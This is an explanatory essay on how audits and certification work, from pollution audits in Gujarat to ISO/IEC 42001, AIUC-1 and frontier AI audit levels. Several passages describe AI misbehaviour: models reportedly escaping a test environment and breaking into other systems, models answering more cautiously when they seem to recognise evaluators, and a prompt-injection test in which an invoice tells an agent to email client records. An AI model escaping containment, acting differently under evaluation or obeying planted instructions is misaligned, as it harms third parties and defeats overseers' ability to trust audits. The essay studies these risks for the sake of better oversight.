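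A firm can gain the reputation that comes with a standard or code without following its rules. Suppose membership brings a firm $100,000 of extra business a year. Following the rules properly costs $60,000, while keeping up the paperwork alone costs $10,000, so an honest member gains $40,000 and a cheat gains $90,000. If an auditor catches half the cheats and the scheme expels them before they earn anything from membership, a cheat can expect $50,000 of business less $10,000 of paperwork, the same $40,000 as an honest member. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the auditor catches more than half. If the scheme never expels anyone, even a perfect auditor makes no difference unless customers hear about the findings and act on them.

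Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes several ways in which self-regulation programmes can go wrong. Two are adverse selection, in which the worst performers are the keenest to join because they have the most to hide, and moral hazard, in which firms relax after joining because nobody can see what they do. King and Lenox found dirtier firms joining Responsible Care, as adverse selection would predict, though these firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn.

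Responsible Care was also weak as a club because it was meant to repair the whole industry's reputation. The public did not distinguish members from non-members, so companies that stayed out could still benefit. Nash observes that trade association codes have emerged in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Those industries badly need a better reputation, but a trade association can pursue one through advertising as well as through cleaner factories.

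Trade associations are also poor enforcers because they depend on their members for money and competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another. King and Lenox suggest that informed outsiders should check compliance and impose penalties. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which a government regulator backed.

### What a neighbour can learn from the certificate

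One plant manager told Potoski and Prakash that the facility flew an ISO 14001 flag. A neighbour who sees that flag can reasonably conclude that the plant has an environmental policy and someone responsible for carrying it out. If a third party issued the certificate, the neighbour can also conclude that an auditor found a working system on the day of the visit. This information is useful because a plant without these things might not even know what it emits.

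ISO 14001 certification does not show how much a plant pollutes, whether its targets are ambitious, or whether it is cleaner than an uncertified plant. It also does not show whether staff follow the procedures when the auditor is away. The same limits apply to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, which is built on the same model.

Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) says ISO 14001 could be an excellent tool for firms that implement it conscientiously, but warns that it was never intended as an instrument of public policy and could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability. Someone living near a certified plant needs to see its targets and several years of its measurements to judge it. In the United States, they can look up some of those measurements in the Toxics Release Inventory, because the law requires plants to report them whether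 or not they are certified.

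## What do AI standards and certificates check?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 14001 to artificial intelligence. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, published it in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can seek a certificate. This includes both an insurer that rents a chatbot and a frontier AI developer, a company that makes the most capable general-purpose models.

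### ISO/IEC 42001: how an organisation manages AI

The organisation first decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover. It then assesses their risks, goes through a list of 38 controls and justifies leaving out any that it does not apply. Three of these controls show how much the standard leaves to the organisation:

- **Impact assessment:** The organisation needs a process for working out how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and it must keep the results. The standard does not say which results should stop a release.
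- **Verification and validation:** The organisation must document how it tests its systems and what criteria it uses. It sets the pass mark itself.
- **Communication of incidents:** The organisation must have a plan for telling users when something goes wrong. This control covers users, not outsiders.

The auditor checks records and questions staff, as with ISO 14001, but does not have to test the model. A pass means the auditor found a working management system within the scope printed on the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

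The standard also does not explain how to run a test. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places such instructions in a separate layer of assessment procedures. Its examples include methods for measuring how accurately a system classifies things and how well image recognition works despite disturbances. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires very different methods.

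Certification is still new. The American accreditor ANAB approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now covers the certifiers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the auditing firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Two months earlier, Amazon's cloud business had announced a certificate for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models from several developers. That certificate concerns how Amazon manages the service, so it provides little information about how another company trained a model that Bedrock offers.

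Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside an audit's scope, customers might mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Schellman sells these audits, so Desai has an interest in higher standards for auditors, but buyers can read the scope to check whether it leaves out major risks.

### IEEE CertifAIEd: one product in one use

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. The programme checks individual products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

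A trained assessor first works out which criteria matter most for the product's intended use. For software that ranks job applicants, bias would be a major concern. The product's owner supplies evidence, the assessor evaluates it, and a certifier decides whether the product receives the certification mark. A pass means that the assessed version met the criteria for that use.

This approach fits a general-purpose model poorly because the developer cannot list every use in advance. One customer may use the model to rank applicants and another to write software. The four areas also leave out some of the largest risks from frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks.

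### AIUC-1: repeated tests of AI agents

AI agents are systems that take actions, such as sending emails or changing files, with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, created a standard for them called AIUC-1. The accounting firm KPMG lists the Cloud Security Alliance, the research organisation MITRE and a law firm as partners in developing it. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies is also involved, so likely buyers can influence the standard.

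AIUC-1 has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a certification support service. Auditors review a company's operational controls once a year, and testers examine its AI agent before certification and at least every three months afterwards. The controls audit covers governance, policies and processes, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Documents alone can be enough to meet some requirements on safety and society.

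To test an agent that processes invoices for an accounting firm, a tester might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to email client records to a stranger. If the agent obeys, a well-written security policy is not enough to pass. A pass means that, for the versions and tools in scope, the agent withstood the tests and the company had the required controls.

Early certificate holders include Fieldguide (2026) and KPMG. Fieldguide makes AI agents for auditors and hired Schellman to audit those agents. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a tool certified. Both certificates cover applications, not the training of frontier models.

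In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced that they would pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination that many business customers already request from software suppliers. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The more demanding version covers how the controls worked over several months. The accountant issues an opinion instead of a certificate.

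SOC 2 could show that only authorised staff can change the invoice agent's permissions, while AIUC-1 tests what the agent does with them. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the joint offering is in a pilot phase and that a full launch is expected in early 2027. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners present it as a review of "business risk". That phrase fits risks to the companies that buy and sell agents better than risks to everyone else.

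### What a full audit of a frontier developer would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. These audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including AIUC and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research.

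Supporters of company-wide audits argue that a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the rest of the company. The public version of a model may have strong safeguards while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. Securing the public service also does little good if a thief can copy the model from the company's training computers.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and study the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Auditors may also need training records, internal documents, interviews with staff and a version of the model without safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed.

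Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some reasoning and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
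| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
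| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. That assumption is risky if competition gives the company strong reasons to hide a problem. AAL-4 is meant for parties who trust each other very little, such as the United States and China if they agreed on AI safety rules.

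Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of AAL-1.

### How much control developers have over today's tests

Most outside evaluators have only the same access as ordinary users. Those who get more usually negotiate a confidential contract with the developer, which can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an evaluation and sometimes get only days. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may also worry about losing access to the next model.

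Developers can weaken a test without intending to. They may switch to a cheaper version of the model when their service is busy, or change the model halfway through an evaluation. They also often decline to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions. If they do train on them, later models may score well because they have already seen the questions.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the freedom to publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

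Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, objects to the company's power to redact and expects auditors who share an office with staff to befriend them. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and access to people is easier to arrange from inside the company. The proposal would therefore improve access but make independence harder to protect.

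### When a certified developer's model turns dangerous

A hypothetical developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for building and operating its main models. In March, the auditor reviews the developer's impact assessments, test records and incident plan and finds them in order. The developer finishes a new model in June, and in July that model escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's computers.

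In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, CFO Dive reports. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate eighteen months earlier. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models were behind a cyber incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

After the accident, investigators could discover any of the following about the imaginary developer:

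| Finding | Could the certificate still be valid? |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the model could break into computer networks | Yes. The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do |
| Managers assessed the risk of escape and accepted it | Yes, if they followed the company's own method and recorded the decision |
| The safety tests missed the behaviour | Yes. The company chose the tests and ran them as planned |
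| The model was a research version outside the printed scope | Yes. The auditor had no duty to examine it |
| Staff skipped the impact assessment for this model | Probably. The auditor would usually demand a correction before considering withdrawal |
| Staff routinely skipped assessments and invented the records later | No. The certifier should suspend or withdraw the certificate once it learns of this |

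The management system could still be useful after the accident, because the developer would have to investigate the cause and correct it, and the auditor could check the correction at the next visit. That might prevent a second accident, but the company whose computers the model attacked could not have concluded from the developer's certificate that such an attack was unlikely.

### Why certifying the model itself is difficult

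If the model were certified as well as the organisation, its certificate could soon be out of date, because a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, safety filters and access to tools, which a developer can change in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Repeating the audit after every small change would be impractical, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new one.

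Automated tools can help customers notice when a service no longer runs the audited model. They compare the service's responses over time and look for a change in the model's statistical "fingerprint". At AAL-2, auditors would use similar fingerprints to check that the model in public use is the one they audited.

Even if nothing changes, tests cover only a small part of what people will do with a model. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 trials and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is far below. At a rate just under 1 in 1,000, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce almost 10,000 failures daily.

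This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers look for requests that testers did not consider. They can divide a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, which a test of single conversations would miss. A test can prove that a serious problem exists, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Models may also behave differently when they appear to be being tested. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no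 longer visible in newer models.

The experiment suggests that a model may behave more carefully with an auditor it can recognise than with the public, though it does not show that models set out to deceive auditors. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt replies that reviewing random conversations does not help people anticipate problems.

The last difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. Brundage and colleagues find that organisations differ on which abilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and often do not write their criteria down. Two auditors could therefore reach different verdicts from the same results. European harmonised standards may settle some criteria for systems covered by EU law, but certifying frontier models would require a limit for risks that are rare, severe and hard to measure.

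### Can continuous assurance solve these problems?

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, while automated monitors would track daily changes in the service. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and would no longer be valid if any of these changed materially.

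This is a good solution to the problem of updates, at least when monitors can detect the change. AIUC-1's quarterly tests partly solve the problem, but if a company alters its agent the day after a test, customers could use the altered version for almost three months before the next test.

Auditors can also check how a company makes decisions, which changes more slowly than its models. In one example AAL-2 finding, the auditor repeats the developer's capability tests and confirms that the developer followed its own release rule. That finding is still useful after a model update if the developer applies the same rule to the new model. Unannounced checks would help guard against the decoupling seen under ISO 14001.

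Monitoring real use also helps with the gaps in testing, because it covers requests that nobody thought to test and shows how the model behaves with ordinary users. But it finds problems only after they occur, which may be too late if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Neither method determines how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can confirm that a developer stayed within its own limit, but someone still has to decide whether that limit is strict enough to protect the people who could be harmed.

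## Who checks the certifiers?

In most certification schemes, the company being audited chooses its auditor, pays it and can hire a different one next time. A paint factory that wants an ISO 14001 certificate can get quotes from several certifiers. Its neighbours, who may rely on that certificate, have no say in which certifier it picks.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The factory can compare certifiers on strictness as well as price. Its managers can ask other companies which certifiers demand the most corrections, and then avoid those. Through this certifier shopping, strict certifiers lose customers to lenient ones, which end up doing more of the audits even if every auditor is honest.

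Shopping for certifiers also lowers the quality of their work. A client that only wants a pass gets no benefit from paying for careful measurement, and a certifier that skips it can offer the lowest price.

The Indian state of Gujarat tried to prevent this with rules. In 1996 its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which the plant would hire and pay. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

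Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had failed. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

### What changed when plants could not choose

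Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

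The researchers also ran these repeat measurements, or back-checks, at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particulates, most of them only just, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

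Under the new rules that figure was about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a fall of 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of the reduction, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

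Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time. When the excess was less than half the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Once the reports became more accurate, the dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk of these penalties, and they were the ones that reduced their pollution.

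The experiment tested the whole package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in who audits whom. The plants pay a fixed price for these audits but do not choose their auditors.

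A private scheme would struggle to copy this. Gujarat could impose an auditor because the law required plants to have one and the regulator could close plants that refused. If the FSC assigned auditors, a forest owner who disliked the one assigned could seek certification under PEFC instead.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed 259 people. The factory supplied the German clothing retailer KiK. Three weeks earlier, it had received a certificate for SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. The Italian certifier RINA issued the certificate on 20 August, according to *Q & A*, a statement by Social Accountability International, which owns the standard.

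Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* accuses the auditor, RINA, of overlooking the lack of a working fire alarm and enough emergency exits. RINA replies that the factory complied when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions later changed. This defence is partly plausible, because someone can lock a door or disconnect an alarm overnight. But Forensic Architecture's *Outsourcing Risk*, an investigation for a group that supported the families, also blames the building's design for adding to the death toll, and the layout is unlikely to have changed in two months.

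The cause of the fire remains unresolved. A Pakistani court sentenced two men to death in 2020 for starting it, but the Supreme Court gave them the benefit of the doubt and acquitted them in 2026 (Dawn, *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case*). The workers needed an alarm and a way out however the fire started.

Families and labour groups complained in 2018 to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for multinational companies. The office mediated and proposed a settlement under which RINA would pay $400,000 and work to improve its audits. The complainants signed, but RINA refused, and the office had no power to impose the deal. The office's final statement, *Italy* (2020), recommends a "humanitarian gesture" without any admission of liability. RINA also declined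 to let the office publish the mediator's report.

According to the OECD's summary, RINA maintained that the audit had followed the accreditation rules. If so, an auditor could follow every rule and still certify a factory where people would soon die.

### The chain above the auditor

Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which was part of SAI until 2007, supervised RINA and the other certifiers it accredited for SA8000. After the fire, RINA reviewed the case internally with SAAS.

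Accreditors oversee most certifiers. The certifier that visits the paint factory follows ISO/IEC 17021, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. Bodies that certify products, processes or services follow ISO/IEC 17065. Both standards require certifiers to control conflicts of interest, employ competent auditors and deal with complaints. An accreditor checks that a certifier meets these requirements by reading its files, interviewing its staff and sitting in on some of its audits.

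Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. SAAS demonstrates its compliance through external audits of its procedures and practices. National accreditors usually evaluate one another. Assessors from other countries visit an accreditor, and if they are satisfied, the other accreditors agree to recognise its work. A German buyer can then rely on a certificate from a certifier with Brazilian accreditation. Two associations used to run these agreements worldwide, one for certification and one for laboratories. In January 2026 a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over from both.

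Sustainability schemes often have additional oversight. Many belong to ISEAL, an association whose code of good practice requires members to consult the people a standard affects, measure what the standard achieves and arrange oversight of certifiers. The FSC relies on Assurance Services International (ASI), which grew out of the FSC's own accreditation unit. ASI's assessors watch certifiers at work and sometimes inspect certified companies themselves after the certifier has left, which is close to a back-check.

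At the top of the chain, accreditors check each other. They understand the work, but each has a reason to avoid harsh criticism because its peers will evaluate it too. Competition between accreditors can make this worse, because a certifier could shop for a lenient accreditor just as a factory shops for a lenient certifier. EU law addresses this by allowing each country only one national accreditor and forbidding these accreditors to compete with each other.

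Much of what accreditors check is also paperwork. Suppose an auditor overlooks a missing fire exit but completes the checklist. An accreditor who reads the file will see a qualified auditor, the right number of days on site and a signed report. Another accreditor who reviews the first one's files is even further removed from the factory. Neither will learn that the exit is missing unless someone inspects the building.

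The evidence that these layers improve results is thin. *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry* (Terwindt and Armstrong, 2019) found that oversight of auditors and sanctions for bad audits in the garment industry were limited in practice. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified and still filed hundreds of false reports. Accreditation may keep out obvious frauds and incompetents, but neither study measured this. In Gujarat, the large improvement came only after plants could no longer choose their auditors and their pollution was measured again.

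### New rules for AI auditors

The same chain has begun to form for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021 for certifiers that audit AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. These include what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs, which should make it harder for a certifier to send an auditor who knows little about AI. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not require auditors to test a model, so accreditation under the new standard does not require it either.

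The British government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, also from 2025, proposes building towards a professional certification or registration scheme for individual auditors, beginning with a code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. Companies remain free to hire an unregistered auditor or none at all. The government considered accrediting assurance firms too, but held off because technical standards for their work were still immature. The roadmap also identifies auditors' limited access to information as a problem and promises £11 million for new assurance methods.

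The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more radical model, which they call regulatory markets. The government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. Every AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

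Hadfield and Clark's model keeps the competition that leads to certifier shopping and relies on the licence to make it safe. That could work for frequent harms, because officials will notice within a year or two if one regulator's clients have twice as many data leaks as another's. Rare catastrophes are much harder to police this way. Suppose a lenient regulator's clients together have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a strict regulator's have a 0.2 per cent chance. After five years, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the lenient regulator has a spotless record. To tell the two apart before a disaster, the government would have to examine their methods itself, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from private regulators.

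### California and Illinois

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, began as something close to a regulatory market, but voluntary for companies. Under an early draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose certified model injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence against liability. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit "but not conclusive".

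The revised rule is better for outsiders. Under the first draft, a lenient certifier could have sold developers protection from claims by people they harmed, so developers would have had far more reason to shop around for one.

Lawmakers weakened the bill in other ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, describes a public commission that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it. The final law has no such commission. It also defines an audit differently. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The final definition covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, which is much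 closer to ISO 14001 than to a test of the model.

By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire these auditors, who must show expertise in assessing AI risks and must not depend on the company they assess for operations or management. That company may pay them market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

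The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not evaluate their own work, and nobody who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months may join the audit team. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft extended that ban for a year afterwards, which would have given auditors less reason to please a future employer.

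Each audit report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any serious gaps in access. This information could help readers a great deal. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, and the company's neighbours, customers and rivals have no right to see it.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the agency, and the law protects the auditor's employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead, and complaints against them go to the state accountancy board. These measures help when somebody knows that an audit was bad. But in Gujarat, both the plant and its auditor benefited from a false report, so neither had a reason to complain. The back-checks exposed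 the false reports without a complaint, but neither California law provides for them.

Illinois has gone further with a new law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. A mandate prevents developers from avoiding scrutiny by not hiring an auditor. But if developers can still choose their auditor, they can shop for a lenient one, and a mandate may even increase demand for lenient auditors, since companies that would rather have no audit must now buy one.

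The models differ on the points that mattered in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat's trial rules | Regulatory markets | California's two laws | UK roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the auditor** | Researchers, by lot | The company, from licensed regulators | The company | The company |
| **Who pays** | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company | The company; designated auditors may not tie fees to results | The company |
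| **Access** | Site visits in three seasons, plus unannounced back-checks | Depends on the regulator's rules and the terms of its licence | No right of access; the auditor must report serious gaps | By agreement with the company |
| **Liability for harm** | Outside the trial | Not part of the basic design | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case | Existing law |
| **Sanctions for bad auditors** | Lower pay; possible loss of certification | Loss of licence | Loss of designation or registration; referral to the Attorney General | Possible loss of professional status, once a scheme exists |

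Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators more access than California requires. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would legally require advanced developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. The developer would still engage the evaluator itself.

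### Could a regulator back-check an AI audit?

Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms served several hundred plants. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and only a handful of companies need such tests. Some evaluators may already have worked for the developer they are assigned. The small market also makes conflicts of interest more serious, because an evaluator that loses one client may lose much of its income.

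Back-checks would be easier to introduce. A public body could select a fifth of an evaluator's tests at random and pay a second team to repeat them on the same version of the model, with the same access. If costs are proportional to the number of tests, repeating a fifth of a basic AAL-1 audit would cost at most about $120,000 on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The developer would have to preserve the tested version and give the second team access to it, which a law could require.

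The Gujarat teams had a large advantage because they were measuring known pollutants with standard equipment, against limits already fixed in law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A back-check would expose an evaluator that skipped a test or softened its findings, but if the test cannot detect the danger, the second team will get the same reassuring result as the first.

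## Can contracts carry safety duties down the AI supply chain?

California gives its registered AI auditors no right of access to the companies they audit. A large customer could obtain that right by refusing to sign a purchase contract without it. In AI, though, most contract duties fall on customers. Developers write the terms, which restrict what customers may do with a model.

Suppose a developer wants to stop people from using its model for phishing, which means tricking someone into revealing a password. Its contract needs four parts. The customer accepts a duty not to use the model for phishing. A flow-down clause passes that duty on to the customer's own customers, who would otherwise not be bound by it. A right to inspect lets the developer demand records, and a remedy, such as closing the account or claiming damages, gives the customer a reason to comply.

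### Following one phishing email

The developer sells its model through a cloud provider. A start-up rents the model from the provider and builds a tool for writing marketing emails. A subscriber uses the tool to write messages that appear to come from a bank, and a retired teacher who receives one types in her password.

| Party | Contract that binds it | What it could see | Whom it could sue for the breach |
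|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its agreement with the cloud provider | Often little, if the cloud provider keeps customers' requests private | The cloud provider, if that company broke its own promises |
| Cloud provider | The same agreement | Account activity and whatever its abuse filters flag | The start-up |
| Start-up | The cloud provider's terms, including the developer's usage policy | Every request and every email, if it keeps logs | The subscriber |
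| Subscriber | The start-up's terms of use | Its own conduct | Nobody |
| Retired teacher | None | The email | Nobody, under these contracts |

The last column follows from privity of contract, the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. The developer has no agreement with the subscriber, so it can only complain to the next company in the chain. Some developers make the start-up accept their terms directly, which allows them to sue the start-up but not to see the emails.

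Privity has exceptions. Since 1999, English law has allowed outsiders to enforce a contract term meant to benefit them, and American courts similarly recognise "third-party beneficiaries". But the parties can exclude such rights, and commercial contracts routinely do. Without relying on the usage policy, the teacher could still sue the subscriber for fraud, if she can find out who it is, or try a negligence claim against the start-up.

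Even a company that can sue has little reason to, because contract damages normally compensate the claimant's own loss, and here the teacher lost the money. The realistic remedy is to close the subscriber's account, but the subscriber can then open another under a false name. The start-up can see the abuse best, but it also earns a fee from the abuser.

### What the developers' terms require

In late 2025 the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overlapped heavily. All three banned fraud and sexual material involving children, and OpenAI and Anthropic also explicitly banned weapons development. Some clauses required safeguards as well. OpenAI required a licensed professional to be involved in tailored legal or medical advice. Google required human supervision when a model made high-risk decisions that could harm someone's rights. Anthropic told builders of consumer products in fields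 such as law and health care to have a qualified person review the output and to tell users that AI had helped produce it. To comply, a builder would have to redesign its product.

The three companies also limited their services to listed countries. In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership rule, which excludes customers more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the customer is based. To enforce such a rule, a provider has to find out who owns each customer, which can be hard when the owners hide behind shell companies.

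Other clauses protect only the developer. All three companies barred customers from using their services to build competing models, but their standard terms did not require the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to tell the start-up what such tests had found.

Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for duties in return, and the law sometimes requires them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical function must have a contractual right to inspect and audit that supplier. But these inspections are meant to protect the bank's own resilience, so they would not necessarily cover a model's ability to help a stranger make a weapon.

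Developers publish some evidence that they enforce their policies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. A month later, Anthropic said it had banned accounts it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had broken the job into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be security testers. Such reports show that the companies sometimes catch serious abuse on their own services, but not what share of abuse they miss, and without that figure nobody can judge how well the policies work.

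### Licences for models that anyone can download

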